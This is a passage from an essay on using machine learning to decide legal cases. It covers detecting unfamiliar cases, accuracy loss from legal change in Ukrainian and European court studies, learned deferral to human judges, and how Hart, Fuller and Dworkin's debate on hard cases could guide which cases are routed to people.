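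Sending this case to a human is sensible because nobody has tested the model on drones, but the case is a false alarm if the goal is to find law that needs reconsideration. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* similarly criticizes monitors that track P(x) alone. They react to any change in the data, whether or not it makes the model less accurate, and waste people's time on checking. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every test for a change in the data was statistically significant but none mattered in practice.

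Some drone cases may well need new law. A homeowner might sue because drones cross her garden at twenty metres forty times a day, and existing rules on trespass and nuisance might not settle whether she can stop them. Her file would also be far from the road accidents in the training data, though perhaps no farther than the windscreen claim. The distance measures how unusual the drones are, so it doesn't show whether existing rules can handle them.

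A novelty detector also becomes less likely to flag a type of case as it is retrained on more examples. After a court has retrained it on a few hundred drone claims, it treats new ones as familiar, including any that show the first judges chose a bad rule.

For many unfamiliar cases, it is better to improve the model so that it can handle them. Li and colleagues recommend that developers choose deliberately between detecting new inputs and handling them, because the two aims can conflict. One common technique trains a model to give low-confidence predictions on a large set of unusual examples. In their tests, it reduced accuracy by more than 10 percent on altered versions of familiar images. If a court trained its model to give low confidence on cases involving drones, the model might also give low confidence on cases involving electric scooters, which it could have handled as ordinary road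 accidents.

### Adding claims, remedies and arguments

So far x has contained only the surface facts. A court could add to it the legal claim, the remedy and the parties' arguments. Two tenants who left without giving a forwarding address would then have different inputs if only one asked the court to abandon the 1962 rule.

This would help because the input could change before the law does. Suppose that in the last year before the overruling, a hundred families in the school example began to argue that separation itself is unlawful even when the schools are equal. Their filings would differ from other families' filings in the argument but not in the facts. A detector that used the arguments could flag the first of these claims and send it to a human while the old precedent was still in force.

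The gain depends on how the system builds the vector. An argument of 60 tokens in a file of 6,000 contributes 1 percent of a plain average. The court would do better to score the arguments separately, or to use a method like AP-OOD that can give more weight to a few tokens. The detector would also find nothing if the tenant had no lawyer and wrote only that she wanted her money back.

Unfamiliar arguments are often bad ones. A landlord who claimed that the state's courts had no authority over him because the flag in the courtroom has a gold fringe would probably get a higher novelty score than the tenant with the 1962 problem. A good argument can also become familiar if the system keeps rejecting it. If 300 tenants copied the same paragraph against the 1962 rule into their claims and the system rejected them all, it would treat the 301st as routine after the next retraining.

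The argument about the thousand claims also holds with richer inputs. If two filings contain the same facts, remedy and arguments, but one comes the day before an overruling and the other the day after, any detector that uses only the filings gives both the same score. Adding the filing date would separate them, but a detector can't tell from the date alone that a court has changed the law. Before the overruling, the model bases its prediction for a tenant who asks the court to abandon the 1962 decision on earlier tenants who asked for the same thing and lost.

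## How models trained on past decisions lose accuracy

In the example of the thousand school claims, a single overruling raised the model's error rate from 5 to 95 percent. Real models usually lose accuracy because statutes, disputes and legal vocabulary all change at once. Researchers have measured the total loss on decisions from Ukraine and the European Court of Human Rights, but not how much of it comes from changes in doctrine.

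### Splitting cases by date

A developer with deposit claims from 2010 to 2025 must keep some for testing. A random split puts claims from every year in both the training set and the test set, so the model may train on one claim from March 2025 and be tested on another from the same month. A chronological split might train the model on claims up to 2021 and test it on later ones, which is closer to how a court would use it.

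A single cut-off date between training and test cases can also mislead. Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair (2024) point out in *ChronosLex* that an event such as Brexit or a Covid-19 lockdown may affect cases on one side of the date more than those on the other. They therefore also moved the date forward in steps, each time training on all earlier cases and testing on those from the period that followed.

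A matrix of training and test periods gives more detail. The researcher divides the decisions into periods, trains a separate model on each, and tests every model on every period.

### Ukrainian decisions before and during the war

In *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Ovcharov (2026) built such a matrix from 428,000 civil and commercial decisions in Ukraine's public court register. The models used the court's statement of the facts to predict whether the court had granted the claim, granted part of it or dismissed it.

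The study measures performance by macro-F1. For each outcome, F1 combines precision (the share of the model's "dismissed" predictions that are right) with recall (the share of actual dismissals it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With a precision of 80 percent and a recall of 50 percent, F1 is about 62 on a scale of 100. Macro-F1 is the average over the outcomes, so a rare outcome counts as much as a common one. These are the results for the smaller of two general-purpose models:

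| Trained on | Tested on 2008–2013 | Tested on 2014–2021 | Tested on 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2008–2013 (pre-war)** | 67.2 | 55.2 | 46.9 |
| **2014–2021 (after Crimea's annexation)** | 69.2 | 64.1 | 48.4 |
| **2022–2026 (full-scale invasion)** | 69.3 | 65.6 | 60.3 |

The pre-war model scored 20.3 points lower on wartime cases than on pre-war ones. The larger general-purpose model lost 27.2 points, and two models pretrained on legal texts lost 11.2 and 12.2. The larger general-purpose model scored 41.0 on wartime cases, not much better than the score of about 33 that random guessing among three equally common outcomes would get.

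These losses overstate the effect of old training data, because wartime cases seem to be harder to predict. Even the model trained on them scored only 60.3. The pre-war model scored 13.4 points lower on the same cases, and that gap is a fairer estimate of the effect of outdated training. The remaining 6.9 points of the pre-war model's loss are the difference between the two models' scores when each is tested on its own period.

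Results from language models also suggest that the wartime cases are harder. A companion paper, *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (Ovcharov, 2026), tested Nemotron Super 3 and Qwen3 235B on 504 decisions without training them on any of the periods. Nemotron's accuracy was still 29 points lower on wartime decisions than on pre-war ones, and Qwen3's was 22 points lower.

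Comparing models on the same test cases also weakens Ovcharov's suggestion that legal pretraining makes models more stable over time, though he notes that the legal models started from a lower score. On wartime cases, the smaller legal model scored 18.4 points lower when trained on pre-war decisions than when trained on wartime decisions, the widest gap of the four models. The pre-war version's score fell little between pre-war and wartime cases because it did badly on both.

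The models transferred better to earlier cases than to later ones. The wartime model in the table scored 69.3 on pre-war cases, slightly above the 67.2 that the pre-war model scored on them. Ovcharov's explanation is that legal language accumulates, so recent decisions contain most of the old law as well as the new. This is plausible for Ukraine, but new law can also replace old law. In Thailand, 55 percent of the legislation that *NitiBench+* counted amended or repealed existing statutes. A model trained only on cases decided after an overruling would presumably do badly on earlier cases about the same point of law.

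The study is a single-author preprint with several weaknesses. The larger legal model's score on pre-war cases is 56.4, 54.2 or 49.2 depending on the table. That 7.2-point range is large compared with the reported loss of 12.2 points. Different numbers of training runs may explain some of it.

All four models are transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, yet they scored well below a simple classifier based on word frequencies, which got 86.5 percent on pre-war cases. The comparison is rough because the companion paper reports this figure as accuracy, while the main study lists it as macro-F1. The companion paper also describes sampling 6,000 decisions per period from a dataset that has only 2,610 pre-war decisions. Ovcharov suggests that the word-frequency classifier picked up explicit outcome phrases, in which case its score partly reflects results already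 stated in the text.

The outcome labels are another problem. A program assigned them by searching each ruling for set phrases. When Ovcharov checked 300 such labels with the help of two language models, all ten "partially granted" labels failed, and he dropped them. "Partially granted" cases make up at least a third of the main study.

### Retraining in date order

Ovcharov also trained models on the three periods in sequence, oldest first. The larger general-purpose model's score on wartime cases rose from 41.6 to 60.6, and its score on pre-war cases rose slightly. Training on wartime decisions alone had already given 59.1, so the main benefit of the sequence was that the model kept its performance on older cases. When he reversed the order, the model lost 12.2 points on wartime cases. Each result comes from one or two runs. The experiments also don't include a model trained on all three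 periods mixed together, so they don't show whether training in sequence works better than training on all the data at once.

Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair split their training data into an older and a newer half and compared the models each half produced. They used six classification tasks drawn from UK legislation, EU legislation, and the 11,000 Strasbourg cases that researchers later used to study selective prediction. The newer half produced better models on all six tasks. For identifying which articles the Strasbourg court found violated, macro-F1 was 47.7 with the older half and 52.3 with the newer. Using both halves gave 53.3, so the older cases still helped.

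Training on one period at a time beat ordinary mixed training on three of the six tasks, all three of which sorted legislation by topic. It did slightly worse on the other three, including both Strasbourg tasks, apparently because the models overfitted to recent data and lost some of what they had learned. Mixing some stored older cases into each new period raised the score for violated articles to 55.9. Many of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so a court should test several retraining methods on its own files.

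### Other courts and newer models

Programs that search for precedents also get worse on later cases. In *ECtHR-PCR*, Santosh, Haddad and Grabmair (2024) built a test of how well programs can use the facts of a European Court of Human Rights case to find the earlier judgments the court cited. They trained two neural search models on cases up to 2014 and tested them on cases from 2018 to 2022. Over those later years, both models declined more than BM25, a standard formula that matches words. They attribute this to later cases citing judgments that the models had not seen in training. If doctrine has recently changed, a judge may need those judgments most.

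Word matching can also become less accurate over time. In *Temporal Decay of Co-Citation Predictability* (2026), another paper by Ovcharov, the word-matching method BM25 became 31 percent worse over 12 years at finding the relevant statutes for Ukrainian decisions. The paper also measured how well the statutes cited in a decision predict one another. This predictability fell by about 4 percent a year from 2012 to 2018 but by only about 1 percent a year after 2020, so the 2022 invasion is unlikely to be the main cause of its decline.

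Large language models are usually trained on both old and new law, so they have to determine which version applies. *LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how five judgment-prediction models handled 31 types of statutory revision. It found significant limitations in the models' responses to these changes, and leading models fell back on outdated concepts.

Models can also apply new law too early. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) tests whether models given a description of a change in Korean law can tell when a court could have reached a particular conclusion. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 answered correctly 5 percent of the time when the conclusion followed the old rule and 60 percent when it followed the new one. Guessing would give 25 percent. With somewhat more reasoning, the figures rose to 43 and 75 percent.

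*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) used 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from before and after the country adopted its Civil Code, and found that simple hints about which law applies at which time substantially improved accuracy. Writing a hint takes much less work than retraining a model, but the writer has to know that the law has changed.

### Four causes of the same loss

Suppose the deposit model's accuracy falls from 90 percent in 2021 to 80 percent in 2025. The input may have changed, because a flood led to a new type of claim about mould or because landlords adopted a template letter that says "restoration" instead of "repainting". Or the outcome on the same facts may have changed, because the legislature capped cleaning charges or the supreme court overruled its 1962 decision on forwarding addresses. A matrix of accuracy by period would show the same ten-point loss for any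 of these causes.

Ovcharov's study mixes all four causes. He mentions martial law, new procedural deadlines, a 2017 judicial reform and new crimes such as collaboration with the aggressor. The new crimes can't explain much of the lost accuracy, because his data contain only civil and commercial cases. For one model, F1 fell by 21.8 points for dismissed claims and by 10.4 for partly granted ones. He attributes the larger fall to new grounds for dismissal under martial law, but doesn't test this.

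Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair compared the vocabulary of Strasbourg cases in which the court had found a violation of the same article, using a measure that is 0 when word frequencies are identical. The older half of the training data differed from the test cases by 0.31 and the newer half by 0.25, so wording drifts even when the legal category stays the same. However, the comparison doesn't separate changes in wording from changes in doctrine, because a court that adopts a new test may also start describing different facts.

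### A test that would isolate doctrine

To measure the effect of doctrine, a researcher would need cases with matching facts decided before and after an overruling. *Mullen* and *Donoghue*, the cases about contaminated drinks, are a natural pair. One pair is too few for a test, but with several hundred pairs, a researcher could train a model on cases from before the overruling and test it on cases from before and after.

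The researcher would also need control cases from the same years, on a point of law that didn't change. The results might look like this:

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claims affected by the overruling** | 90% | 40% | −50 points |
| **Control claims** | 90% | 82% | −8 points |

Accuracy on the control claims falls 8 points because of changes in wording and in the mix of cases. If those changes affected both groups equally, the other 42 points would come from the new doctrine. The facts should come from the parties' filings, because judges may describe them differently after the law changes. If the 1962 decision were overruled, for example, a judge would be more likely to mention that the landlord had the tenant's phone number.

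No published study seems to have run this test on an overruling. Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair note that running it for the Strasbourg court would require several nearly identical cases with different outcomes, which are hard to find. Overrulings are also rare. Jung and colleagues cite a count of 498 decisions by the full bench of South Korea's Supreme Court between 1993 and 2023, and only some of those clearly changed a precedent.

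Another approach is to keep the facts the same and change the law. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026) does this for environmental penalties, testing a model on the same facts with the real legal provision and with a version altered by GPT-5.5. The model should change its answer only if the alteration matters. This isolates the effect of the rule very well, but it only tests whether a model follows a provision in the prompt. A model trained on old judgments would have no such text to alert it that a precedent had been overruled.

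Jung and colleagues come closest to separating the causes in real court decisions. They used Korean judgments from before and after legal changes to write 100 questions about why the result changed. The four possible answers are new statutory text, a reversed precedent, changed social values and changed factual circumstances. The best score was about 90 percent on changes in statutory text but 54 percent on reversed precedents. The models received a description of each change, so the test measures whether they can classify a known change, not how much accuracy a predictor loses when a precedent is reversed.

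*Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) asked models to identify overrulings in US Supreme Court cases. The models did worse on older cases, even though the dataset used opinions with explicit overruling language. This study, too, tests whether models recognise a change after a court has announced it.

### Why retraining comes after the change

A model can learn a new outcome only from cases already decided that way. Ovcharov's larger model gained 19 points on wartime cases because its training set included 120,000 wartime cases that Ukrainian courts had already decided. The deposit model could likewise learn that tenants without a forwarding address now win, but only after the supreme court had changed the rule and other courts had applied it. Until then, even if a state retrained the model every night, the new files would still support the 1962 rule.

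Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair hope that recent data contain signs of coming shifts. They could when judges narrow a rule gradually. If the share of these tenants who win rises from 5 to 15 to 30 percent over three years, a model might reasonably predict a further rise. But the trend would exist only because human judges had found grounds to distinguish the 1962 decision.

A trial court may not disregard a supreme court decision because of a forecast, even an accurate one, that the supreme court will overrule it. But a state could use the forecast as a reason to send the tenant's claim to a judge.

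## Learning when to defer to a human decision-maker

Sending a case to a judge helps only if the judge is likely to decide it better than the model would. A confidence threshold doesn't test this. Chow's rule, for example, assigns a fixed penalty to human review, regardless of how likely the judge is to get the case wrong. Learning to defer accounts for the judge's errors by training the model together with a rule that hands over a case when the judge's expected loss, including the cost of the review, is lower than the model's.

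### The joint loss and the optimal rule

Training requires three things for each past case: the facts x, the correct answer y, and the answer m that a human gave. The program learns a classifier h(x), which gives the machine's answer, and a rejector r(x), which is 1 if a human should decide and 0 if the machine should. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the error rate of the whole system as:

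L(h, r) = average of [ 1{h(x) ≠ y} × 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} × 1{r(x) = 1} ]

Each 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise. A case therefore adds to the loss if the machine keeps it and gets it wrong, or if the human receives it and gets it wrong. To minimise this loss, the system should defer whenever the human is at least as likely to be right as the machine's best answer:

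P(m = y | x) ≥ max P(y | x)

Reviews also cost money. If E is again the cost of a wrong judgment and R the cost of a review, the system should defer when:

R + E × (judge's chance of error) < E × (machine's chance of error)

Here are three deposit claims, with the earlier figures of $600 for an error and $60 for a review. The error rates are invented.

| Claim | Machine errs | Judge errs | Cost if machine decides | Cost if judge decides | Who decides |
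|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scuffed walls, dark photographs | 40% | 10% | $240 | $60 + $60 = $120 | Judge |
| Smoke smell, flat since repainted | 40% | 35% | $240 | $60 + $210 = $270 | Machine |
| Scuffed walls, clear photographs | 6% | 5% | $36 | $60 + $30 = $90 | Machine |

In the first claim, the judge can ask the tenant for better photographs. In the second, the smell has gone and the judge would be guessing too. A confidence threshold of 0.90 would send both claims to the judge because the machine's confidence is equally low for each, while learned deferral would send only the first. Some tenants would object to losing the second claim to a machine that is wrong 40 percent of the time. They might value a hearing even if it made the result no more accurate, but the loss function doesn't include that value.

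### Where the method came from

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced learning to defer and proved that abstention is a special case of it. The two methods have the same objective if the human's expected loss is the same on every case, but they differ when the human is better at some cases than others.

The loss above is hard to minimise in training because it jumps between 0 and 1, so Mozannar and Sontag replaced it with a smooth substitute. The substitute treats "defer" as one more answer, alongside "tenant wins" and "landlord wins". Training always raises the score of the correct answer, and it also raises the score of "defer" on cases the human got right. They proved that the substitute is consistent, which means that minimising it over all possible functions gives the optimal rule.

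It can be a mistake to train the machine first and compare its confidence with the human's afterwards. A simple model trained alone on two very different groups of cases may do badly on both. If the human handles one group perfectly, joint training can fit the model to the other group instead.

Consistency is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) recounts that in 2023 Mozannar and colleagues showed that earlier consistent losses could miss a good pair of linear functions, even when an error-free pair existed. Newer losses fix this, and work from 2025 extends the guarantees to several human experts.

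### Tests on legal data

Researchers do not seem to have tested learned deferral with real judges or tribunal members. The closest test, by Madras and colleagues, used COMPAS, a set of American criminal defendants' records. They trained a model on 7,718 records to predict whether a defendant would reoffend, and tested it on 3,309. A second model stood in for the judge. Its error rate was 24 percent, compared with 29 percent for the baseline model.

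The simulated judge was better because the researchers told it which defendants had gone on to reoffend violently, which no judge at a bail hearing knows. In another version, they reversed 30 percent of the judge's decisions on defendants younger than average, making it less accurate overall than the model. The learned rule then deferred more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones to the judge, and the best combinations beat both the judge and the model alone. This shows that the method can detect where a human is less accurate when the difference is large and depends on one recorded fact.

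*Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) is closer to real adjudication but tests abstention. Its cases, built with Colorado's labor department, concern eligibility decisions, and some omit a fact the decision depends on. Four leading AI platforms had the statute and official guidance, yet averaged 15 percent accuracy on the incomplete cases because they answered yes or no when they should have withheld a decision. More detailed instructions made them withhold decisions on clear cases too. A method that works through a checklist of evidence reached 89 percent accuracy overall. The experiment didn't measure how well a human adjudicator would do on the cases where the system withheld a decision.

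A court could not run such a test on ordinary closed cases alone, because the correct answer on record (y) is the judge's own decision (m). The judge therefore appears never to err, and learned deferral reduces to abstention. To measure judges' errors, the court would need a second opinion on the same cases, from an appeal or from another judge who decides a sample again.

### When there are too few judges

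Human review can be hurried. Staff at the Los Angeles Superior Court receive up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, according to *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026). Court attorneys have a few minutes per case to check about a dozen statutory requirements. Sending these attorneys more cases would presumably raise their error rate or lengthen the queue.

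*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) lets the cost of a review depend on the queue. Suppose a judge clears one deposit claim a day, each day of waiting costs $1, and a wrong decision costs $600. With 60 claims waiting, one more review costs about $120, of which $60 is for the judge's time and $60 is for the delay. The machine should then decide any claim on which its chance of error is at most 120 / 600, or 20 percent, compared with 10 percent when the queue is empty. The threshold would be higher if new claims kept arriving, because they would wait longer too.

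Deferring cases according to how busy judges are is efficient, but the same claim would go to a judge in a quiet week and a machine in a busy one. A tenant could fairly object to having that depend on how many other people had sued.

Saketos and colleagues also address missing feedback, since the system gets feedback on the model's accuracy only from the cases it defers. If a few early reviews make the model look more reliable than it is, the system may stop deferring that type of case and never get the feedback needed to correct this estimate. Their algorithm uses a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy until enough reviews have come in. The algorithm assumes that the experts are always right, which gives up the original advantage of learning to defer.

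*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that human accuracy stays constant. One of its simulated reviewers starts at 90 percent accuracy, improves to 100 percent and then declines towards 70 percent as the number of cases grows. The system counts how many cases the reviewer has decided and may give a hard one to the machine late in the session. The method was more accurate than earlier ones at every workload tested, but the tests used only image tasks and simulated reviewers.

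A court with limited staff should also compare how much human review different models require. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records, in which the system applies a clinical standard to a file and gives a verdict. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8 percent of audits and Sonnet 5 in 72.5 percent. Reaching 76 percent accuracy required people to review 39.2 percent of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6 percent of Sonnet 5's. At those rates, a court with 10,000 cases would have to review 960 more of them with GPT-5.4, even though its accuracy without review was slightly higher.

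### A bad but binding precedent

None of this helps the tenant who left no forwarding address. Under the 1962 decision, the correct label for her case is "tenant loses", and both the machine and a trial judge would give that label. Deferring would cost $60 and reduce the expected cost of errors by at most $6, so the machine keeps the case.

Making reviews free wouldn't single out her claim either, because the system would defer it along with every other claim on which the judge is at least as reliable as the machine.

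The loss can even penalize judges who look for a way around the rule. Suppose a third of the state's trial judges distinguish the 1962 decision and rule for such tenants, and an appeal court reverses them. If the labels come from the appeal court, the trial judges as a group are marked wrong on a third of these claims. The expected cost of deferring rises from $60 to $260, and the program learns that humans handle this type of case badly.

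Changing the label may not fix this. Suppose somebody decides the rule is wrong and relabels her claim "tenant wins". The machine, still trained on the old outcomes, is now almost certain to be wrong, at an expected cost of $594. But a trial judge who follows the precedent is also wrong, and costs $60 + $600 = $660, so the machine still keeps the case. Deferring is cheaper only if the judge has more than an 11 percent chance of finding grounds to distinguish the precedent.

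The human who receives the case matters as much as the label. Methods for deferring to several experts could in principle include the state supreme court as one of them, since it can overrule its own decisions. But if a hearing there costs $40,000 and an error costs the tenant $600, these methods would never send the claim to the court, because their loss function counts only the effect on that tenant.

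The reward would therefore have to include the other people the rule affects. If 1,000 tenants a year lose their deposits under it, and the state counts each loss as a $600 error for ten years, correcting the rule is worth $6 million. With a 5 percent chance that the court would overrule its decision, a hearing has an expected value of $300,000, well above its cost. But the court needs to hear only one such claim. A loss function that scores each case separately would send the court all 1,000, so the system would also need to track which questions are already before the court.

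The closed deposit files contain none of these new inputs. The legislature could set the value of correcting a rule, and the supreme court could list precedents it is willing to reconsider. A panel of lawyers could rate old rules, or researchers could use past overrulings as labels of doctrinal significance. Each source has its own limits. A panel of lawyers in 1903 would probably have rated *Plessy* as sound, given the consensus that Burch described that year. And if the supreme court listed the 1962 decision, a clerk could escalate the affected claims by searching for the rule, without needing learned deferral.

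### What people do with deferred cases

Deferral also assumes that a human decides as well in the combined system as without it. Judges might rely on the machine's answer, but the evidence on risk scores is fairly reassuring. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on criminal justice, finds that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomised trial in which a judge received a risk assessment in only some cases. The recommendations didn't make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with the risk score or a language model would have made those decisions less accurate.

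A judge who sees a risk score still has to write the decision, though. A finished draft is easier to adopt unchanged, so these results may not carry over to systems like the AI Arbitrator. A system could also withhold its answer on some cases. In *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026), the human makes every decision and the program learns what information to show.

Public opinion is unlikely to expose careless review. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 people judged sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants considered algorithms less fair than humans, but the gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even if the review was minimal. Among Black liberals, the gap only narrowed. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed process look legitimate.

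Prediction sets might help reviewers more than a single suggested answer. Saka cites a randomised study by Cresswell and colleagues in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with sets of a fixed size. He also cites Hullman and colleagues, who caution that the benefit depends on how the set is presented and what else the reviewer knows. In a deposit claim, a set containing both "tenant wins" and "landlord wins" would show the judge only that the prediction is uncertain. Narrowing 14 Convention articles to three would be more useful.

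Deferral also changes the mix of cases people see. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where the rarer diagnosis made up about 3 percent of the training images. When the methods deferred 10 percent of all cases, they deferred 38 to 48 percent of the cases with the rarer diagnosis.

The researchers then asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Some saw equal numbers of each, while others saw 90 percent of one kind. The balanced group classified smooth galaxies correctly 72 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for people who saw mostly smooth galaxies. People who saw mostly non-smooth galaxies were also less accurate on non-smooth ones than the balanced group. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

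Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expect a mixture of answers and start to doubt themselves after a long run of the same one. In the unbalanced groups, the longer the run, the more likely a change of answer was to be wrong. If most deferred deposit claims favored landlords, a judge might rule for the ninth tenant because the previous eight had lost. The researchers suggest telling reviewers that the mix may be uneven. A trained judge who writes reasons may be less prone to this than an online volunteer looking at galaxies.

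One session of 150 images can't show whether judges would lose skill after years of seeing only escalated claims. But they would certainly no longer know what happens in the other claims. If the machine decides every claim under the 1962 rule, no trial judge will notice how many of the tenants who lose had given their landlord a phone number.

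## Easy cases, hard cases and open texture

Lawyers distinguished easy cases from hard ones long before automated classifiers existed. A hard case is one that existing legal materials do not clearly settle, or whose settled answer is open to serious challenge. The best-known debate about what makes a case easy began in 1958 with a hypothetical rule banning vehicles from a park. A court could turn either side's position into a rule for routing cases.

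### Vehicles in the park

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but less clearly bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases around it. He later called this uncertainty at the edges "open texture". A judge can simply apply the rule to a case in the core, but in the penumbra has to make a choice that the words do not settle, ideally by considering what the rule is for.

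A programmer might try to get rid of the penumbra by defining "vehicle". Hart discusses defining it as something normally used on land, able to carry a person, and self-propelled. This definition would ban a child's electric car and let in every bicycle. A program using it would classify every bicycle with full confidence, so a confidence threshold would never escalate one. Whether the rule should cover bicycles would still be open to doubt, but whoever wrote the definition would have settled the question in advance, perhaps without thinking about bicycles.

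Lon Fuller, a law professor at Harvard, replied in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958) that even the core depends on purpose. In his view, a car is an easy case because it falls within the rule whatever its purpose, since a noisy car both disturbs the quiet and endangers people out walking. He also asked about a group of patriots who want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial, where it would not disturb the quiet or endanger walkers.

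Fuller's other example is a law that fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station. The police arrest two men. One is a passenger who fell asleep sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m. The other had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. A program that checked only for sleep would fine the passenger and release the other man. Fuller asks whether a judge who did the opposite would be disloyal to the law.

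Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, prefers Fuller's station example to his truck example, because a truck fixed to a pedestal has arguably stopped being a vehicle, while the passenger is certainly asleep. He also thinks the truck example helps Hart, because it works only if "vehicle" has a meaning apart from the rule's purpose. Nobody would worry that the rule bans a bed of poppies, because a bed of poppies is not a vehicle.

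Schauer thinks the deeper disagreement is about how formal a legal system should be. When a rule's clear words produce a bad result, one system may require judges to follow the words and another may let judges depart from them. If so, software can't determine from the file alone whether the sleeping passenger is an easy case, because the state first has to decide how much it values following the wording of its rules.

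### *Riggs v. Palmer*

Francis Palmer, who owned a farm in New York, made a will in 1880 that left small sums to his two daughters and most of his estate to his grandson Elmer. In 1882 Elmer, aged sixteen, poisoned him, partly to stop him from changing the will. Elmer then claimed the property, and the daughters sued.

The will was valid, and a New York statute listed the only ways to revoke or alter a will. None had been used, so the lower courts ruled for Elmer. In 1889 the state's highest court reversed in *Riggs v. Palmer*. Judge Earl accepted that the statutes, "if literally construed", gave the property to the murderer. But he found it inconceivable that the legislature had intended this. He added that statutes are also subject to general maxims of the common law, including the maxim that nobody may acquire property by his own crime.

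Judge Gray dissented. He said he would gladly agree with the aunts if conscience could decide the matter, but "the rigid rules of law" bound the court. He relied on an 1854 New York decision about a man of 89 who wanted to leave his daughter more, but whose son had the will and refused to hand it over. The court still enforced the will as written.

As Schauer points out, the majority and Judge Gray's dissent agreed on the plain meaning of the statute. A program that measured doubt about the wording would have found none and awarded Elmer the farm. A detector of unfamiliar facts might have helped his aunts by sending the case to a human judge, since Gray believed the state had no precedent for the facts.

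Dworkin (1967), in *The Model of Rules*, used *Riggs* to argue that law contains principles as well as rules. A rule either applies to a case or doesn't, but a judge must weigh a principle, such as the one against profiting from one's own wrong, against other principles. Andrei Marmor's *No Easy Cases?* (1990) explains how this differs from Hart's position. Legal positivists such as Hart define a hard case as one that existing legal standards do not determine. Dworkin denies that the law leaves such cases undetermined. In his view, the judge still has to find the law's answer. Fallon (2013), in *In Memoriam*, recalls Dworkin's lectures building to the conclusion that finding it requires interpretation.

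*Are there any rules?* disputes the conclusion Dworkin drew from *Riggs*, arguing that people can disagree deeply about what a rule requires even if law is a system of rules. A routing scheme can use Dworkin's point without settling that dispute. The rules gave a clear answer in *Riggs*, but principle made the case hard, and the same is true of the tenant who left no forwarding address. The 1962 rule against her is clear, but she loses $1,400 for an omission that may have caused her landlord no trouble, and a lawyer could argue that the law should not impose a penalty so far out of proportion to the harm. Clear wording is therefore not enough to make a case safe to automate.

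*Riggs* has since become an easy case. New York Appellate Digest's *Husband, Criminally Responsible for the Death of His Mother-in-Law, Could Not Inherit* (2014) reports a decision in which the court treated the *Riggs* principle as "deeply rooted" in the state's common law. The court applied it to a man who would have received his mother-in-law's estate indirectly, after his wife's death.

### Turning the theories into routing rules

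Hart, Fuller and Dworkin were writing about judges, so the following rules are adaptations.

- **Hart:** automate a case if its facts are a standard instance of what the rule covers.
- **Fuller:** automate it if the result would be the same under every plausible purpose of the rule.
- **Dworkin:** automate it if the rules give a clear answer and no principle of serious weight points the other way.

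| Case | Hart | Fuller | Dworkin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in the park | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Passenger asleep in the station | Machine | Human | Human |
| *Riggs* | Machine | Human | Human |
| Tenant with no forwarding address | Machine | Human | Human |
| *Brown* in 1951 | Machine | Machine | Human |

Schauer's account suggests that a strictly formal state could use Hart's rule, while a state that lets judges depart from clear words would need one closer to Fuller's or Dworkin's.

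Fuller's rule escalates the tenant's case because the 1962 decision may serve no purpose when the landlord has her phone number. To apply the rule, the program would need a record of the decision's purpose, which the court may not have written down. The rule also fails to escalate *Brown*, because there was no gap between the Kansas statute's words and its purpose. The statute existed to let cities separate children by race, and Topeka's schools did that.

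The entry for *Brown* under Hart is debatable. Hart says the broad phrases of a constitution have a penumbra too, and "equal protection" is probably one of those phrases. A program given only those words might have escalated the case, but one also given *Plessy* would have treated the question as settled, as the Kansas judges did.

Only Dworkin's rule escalates *Brown*, but it is also the hardest to apply because almost any legal rule conflicts with some principle. A tenant who sues one day after the deadline loses a good claim, but if that were enough to escalate a case, judges would have to read every late claim. The law also lets some people profit from their own wrongs. In many places, a person who occupies someone else's land for long enough without permission can become its owner.

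The program would therefore need a weight for each principle. If it had learned the weights from the school segregation decisions before *Brown*, it would have given equality very little weight. The entry in the table is "Human" only if somebody gave equality more weight than the courts had.

A court also cannot easily predict from published decisions how many cases each rule would escalate. Hart complained that the American legal realists studied difficult appeals and concluded that law in general was uncertain. Schauer notes that one of them, Karl Llewellyn, had already conceded that litigated cases are unrepresentative, comparing them to "homicidal mania or sleeping sickness" in normal life. Hard cases are far more common among appeal decisions than in a small-claims court, so a router's escalation rate on appeals would not predict its rate there.

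### Precedents as lists of factors

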